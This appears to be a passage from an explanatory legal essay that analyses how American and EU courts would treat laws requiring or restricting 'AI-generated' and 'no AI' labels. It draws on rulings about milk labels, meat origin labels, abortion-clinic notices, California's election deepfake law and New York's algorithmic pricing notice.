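The Sixth Circuit reasoned that milk from untreated cows certainly contains no synthetic hormone, while other milk might contain some that nobody could yet detect. The Ninth Circuit later applied the same reasoning to sugar from genetically modified beets. The Sixth Circuit also relied, more doubtfully, on evidence from opponents of the Ohio rule that the two kinds of milk differ in other ways, although the FDA had found no measurable difference. A legal blog post, *Sixth Circuit invalidates milk labeling rule* (2010),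 criticises parts of the decision for seeming sceptical of consumer protection in general.

Ohio had little evidence that the claims misled anyone. It relied on the FDA's guidance and about 2,700 public comments, only 70 of which supported the rule by the dairies' estimate. One confused commenter had learned about the hormone from her oncologist, not from a label. This evidence was too weak to justify a ban but strong enough to make dairies add a sentence. Ohio couldn't stop them from using an asterisk to put that sentence elsewhere on the carton, because it had no evidence that shoppers would miss it.

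The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, called the Ohio decision "entirely consistent" with the Vermont one. Both rulings left dairies largely free to choose whether to mention the hormone. A state therefore can't simply ban honest "no AI" claims to protect people who use AI from stigma, but it can probably require context if the claims might mislead.

### What context "no AI" would need

The FDA's preference for describing the process suits AI labels even better than milk labels. "Written by a person without generative AI" describes how the text was produced, while "AI-free text" suggests that AI leaves something behind in the words.

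The rest of the FDA's advice is harder to apply to AI labels. The FDA had studied the milk before it told dairies what to print. No comparable review could show that there is no significant difference between human and AI writing in general, since a chatbot may be reliable on one subject and wrong about another. For novels, such a statement would be a literary opinion, and a state that forced novelists to print it would invite a separate First Amendment challenge.

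More modest context would work. A photographer could print "Taken with a camera, without AI. This does not verify the caption." Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false claims gain credibility beside human-made images, and this note would help with that problem. An illustrator could give her reasons, such as "I draw by hand because I enjoy it", without suggesting that her pictures are better.

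Some true "no AI" claims could still mislead. The Sixth Circuit said that if Ohio's testing kept antibiotics out of all milk, an "antibiotic-free" label would wrongly imply that other milk contained them. By the same reasoning, "AI-free" on a reprint of *Pride and Prejudice* could mislead buyers about other editions.

### Origin labels and notices about abortion

Meat companies challenged the 2013 rule on origin labels, arguing that consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify it. In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the rule and held that the lenient *Zauderer* test can apply even when a label's purpose isn't to prevent deception.

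The government still needed an adequate reason, and the majority found several. Congress had required origin labels on various goods since 1890, shoppers had shown an interest in where food came from, and labels could limit market damage when contaminated food came from one country. In one survey, more than 70% of consumers said they would pay for the information, but the judges gave this limited weight because people can say yes in a survey without spending anything.

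Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but rejected the government's broadest argument, that informing consumers is reason enough to require a label. He pointed out that some people might want to know whether a doctor had performed abortions or which party a shop's owners supported. He upheld the labels because of the long tradition of supporting American producers. AI labels have no similar tradition behind them, so a state would need other reasons, such as preventing deception or fraud.

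The Vermont and meat decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the Second Circuit found that Vermont had no reason for its law beyond consumer curiosity, while the D.C. Circuit found that the federal government had several reasons for its rule. The Second Circuit later applied the *Zauderer* test to laws with aims other than preventing deception, including New York City's rule on calorie counts in restaurants.

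Four years after the meat case, the Supreme Court set firmer limits in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to say that they were unlicensed. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the notice probably failed even the lenient test, because California hadn't shown that it addressed a real problem and the required wording could overwhelm a short advert.

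In NIFLA, the Court said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A state defending an AI label would need to show that the label is such a disclosure.

### California's election deepfakes

California's AB 2839 allowed lawsuits over realistic digital fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label identifying it as manipulated for satire or parody. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued along with the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist.

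In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs challenging California's election deepfake law. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. However, the law punished fakes that hurt candidates but not those that helped them, and it let almost anyone who received a fake sue. He thought the state could have tried less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public education or a ban limited to lies about when and where to vote.

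California argued that the satire label was a simple disclosure. Mendez replied that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. The required label was also so large that it would often fill the screen. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

California's law would have failed even with a smaller label, because satirists would still have had to label their work while people who made more harmful fakes in earnest would not. Requiring labels on all deceptive fakes would address that criticism, but it would compel more political speech and still face strict scrutiny. The order protects only the people who sued, so it doesn't formally stop California from enforcing the law against others.

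Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. The judge relied on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, so the ruling does little to settle whether requiring AI labels violates free speech.

### New York's algorithm notice

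Governments have done better in court when defending commercial disclosure requirements. New York requires retailers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when they use customers' personal data to set individual prices. *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed a challenge from the National Retail Federation, finding the notice a reasonable way to help consumers understand how sellers set prices.

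The retailers argued that a notice can be literally true and still mislead. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes Rakoff's answer that the notice is "necessarily accurate", because the law applies only when a retailer has set a price this way, and that the retailers hadn't plausibly shown how it would mislead anyone.

The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, which had blocked Vermont's milk label. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief National Retail Federation v. James Second Circuit* argues for strict scrutiny and says the state has shown only "mere consumer curiosity". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026) compares the notice to a cigarette warning. On the other side, the privacy group EPIC (2026) cites privacy and fairness concerns, which would give the state an interest beyond curiosity.

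A California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data has also survived an early court challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in March, in a case brought by xAI, that the law is likely constitutional. Both laws require companies to describe their own commercial practices, which is very different from requiring satirists to label their jokes.

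### Is "AI-generated" factual and uncontroversial?

A state could follow New York's approach and require the words "contains AI-generated text" only on books that contain it. The notice would always be literally true, but opponents would have better evidence that it misleads than the retailers had. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that readers take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that AI did everything. That label would be vulnerable to challenge on the historical novel that an AI tool had partly rewritten. "Written by a person, edited with AI" would be easier to defend, so the more informative label is probably also safer in court.

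Whether the label is "uncontroversial" depends on whether courts apply that word to the accuracy of the statement or to the whole subject. A well-drafted AI label should pass under the first reading, but under the second, opponents could cite the bitter dispute over whether AI art exploits artists. The first reading makes more sense, because a seller can disclose that software made a picture without taking a side in that dispute, just as a seller can use a "Born in Canada" label without taking a side on trade policy. A label that began with "Warning" would be harder to defend.

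### Adverts, novels and news

Governments can most easily require AI labels in advertising, but even there, the court in the meat case said that a disclosure must relate to the product or service on offer. The label "This customer is AI-generated" on a toothpaste advert describes the advert, not the toothpaste. If the AI-generated customer praises the toothpaste, the state can argue that the label prevents deception. That argument is weaker for a label on an AI-generated beach in the background.

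Novels are harder to classify because the text has full First Amendment protection, even when sold for profit, but the cover and shop listing also advertise a product. If a court treated New York's proposed notice as product information, the state could argue for the *Zauderer* test, but strict scrutiny would probably apply if the court treated the cover as part of the creative work. Requiring the notice only in shop listings would be legally safer, and buyers would still see it before paying.

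News and political content have the strongest protection. A newspaper required to label an article on a council's budget because a chatbot drafted it could object that the state was dictating part of its reporting. So under American law it is hardest to require labels on realistic political fakes, where a missing label can do the most damage, and easiest to require them on adverts.

The Constitution also limits laws that police only claims. A state can punish a bookseller who falsely advertises a novel as human-written, but Mendez noted that the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies. A state may therefore be unable to punish people who aren't selling anything, such as someone who insists that a fake explosion is real, unless the lie causes a specific harm, as fraud does.

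### The European test

In the EU, a challenge to Article 50's labelling duty would depend mainly on whether the duty is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but it allows limits that serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Judges weigh the burden against the benefit without first having to decide whether a label is "uncontroversial". They have accepted stronger measures than Ohio's. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain claims on tobacco packaging, even true ones, because of the danger to health.

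Article 50's exceptions should help it pass that test, because they lighten the duty for art and remove it for text an editor has reviewed. In the United States, the same distinctions could count against a similar law. Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's law partly because it treated subjects and speakers differently, and Article 50 has one rule for text on public matters and another for fiction.
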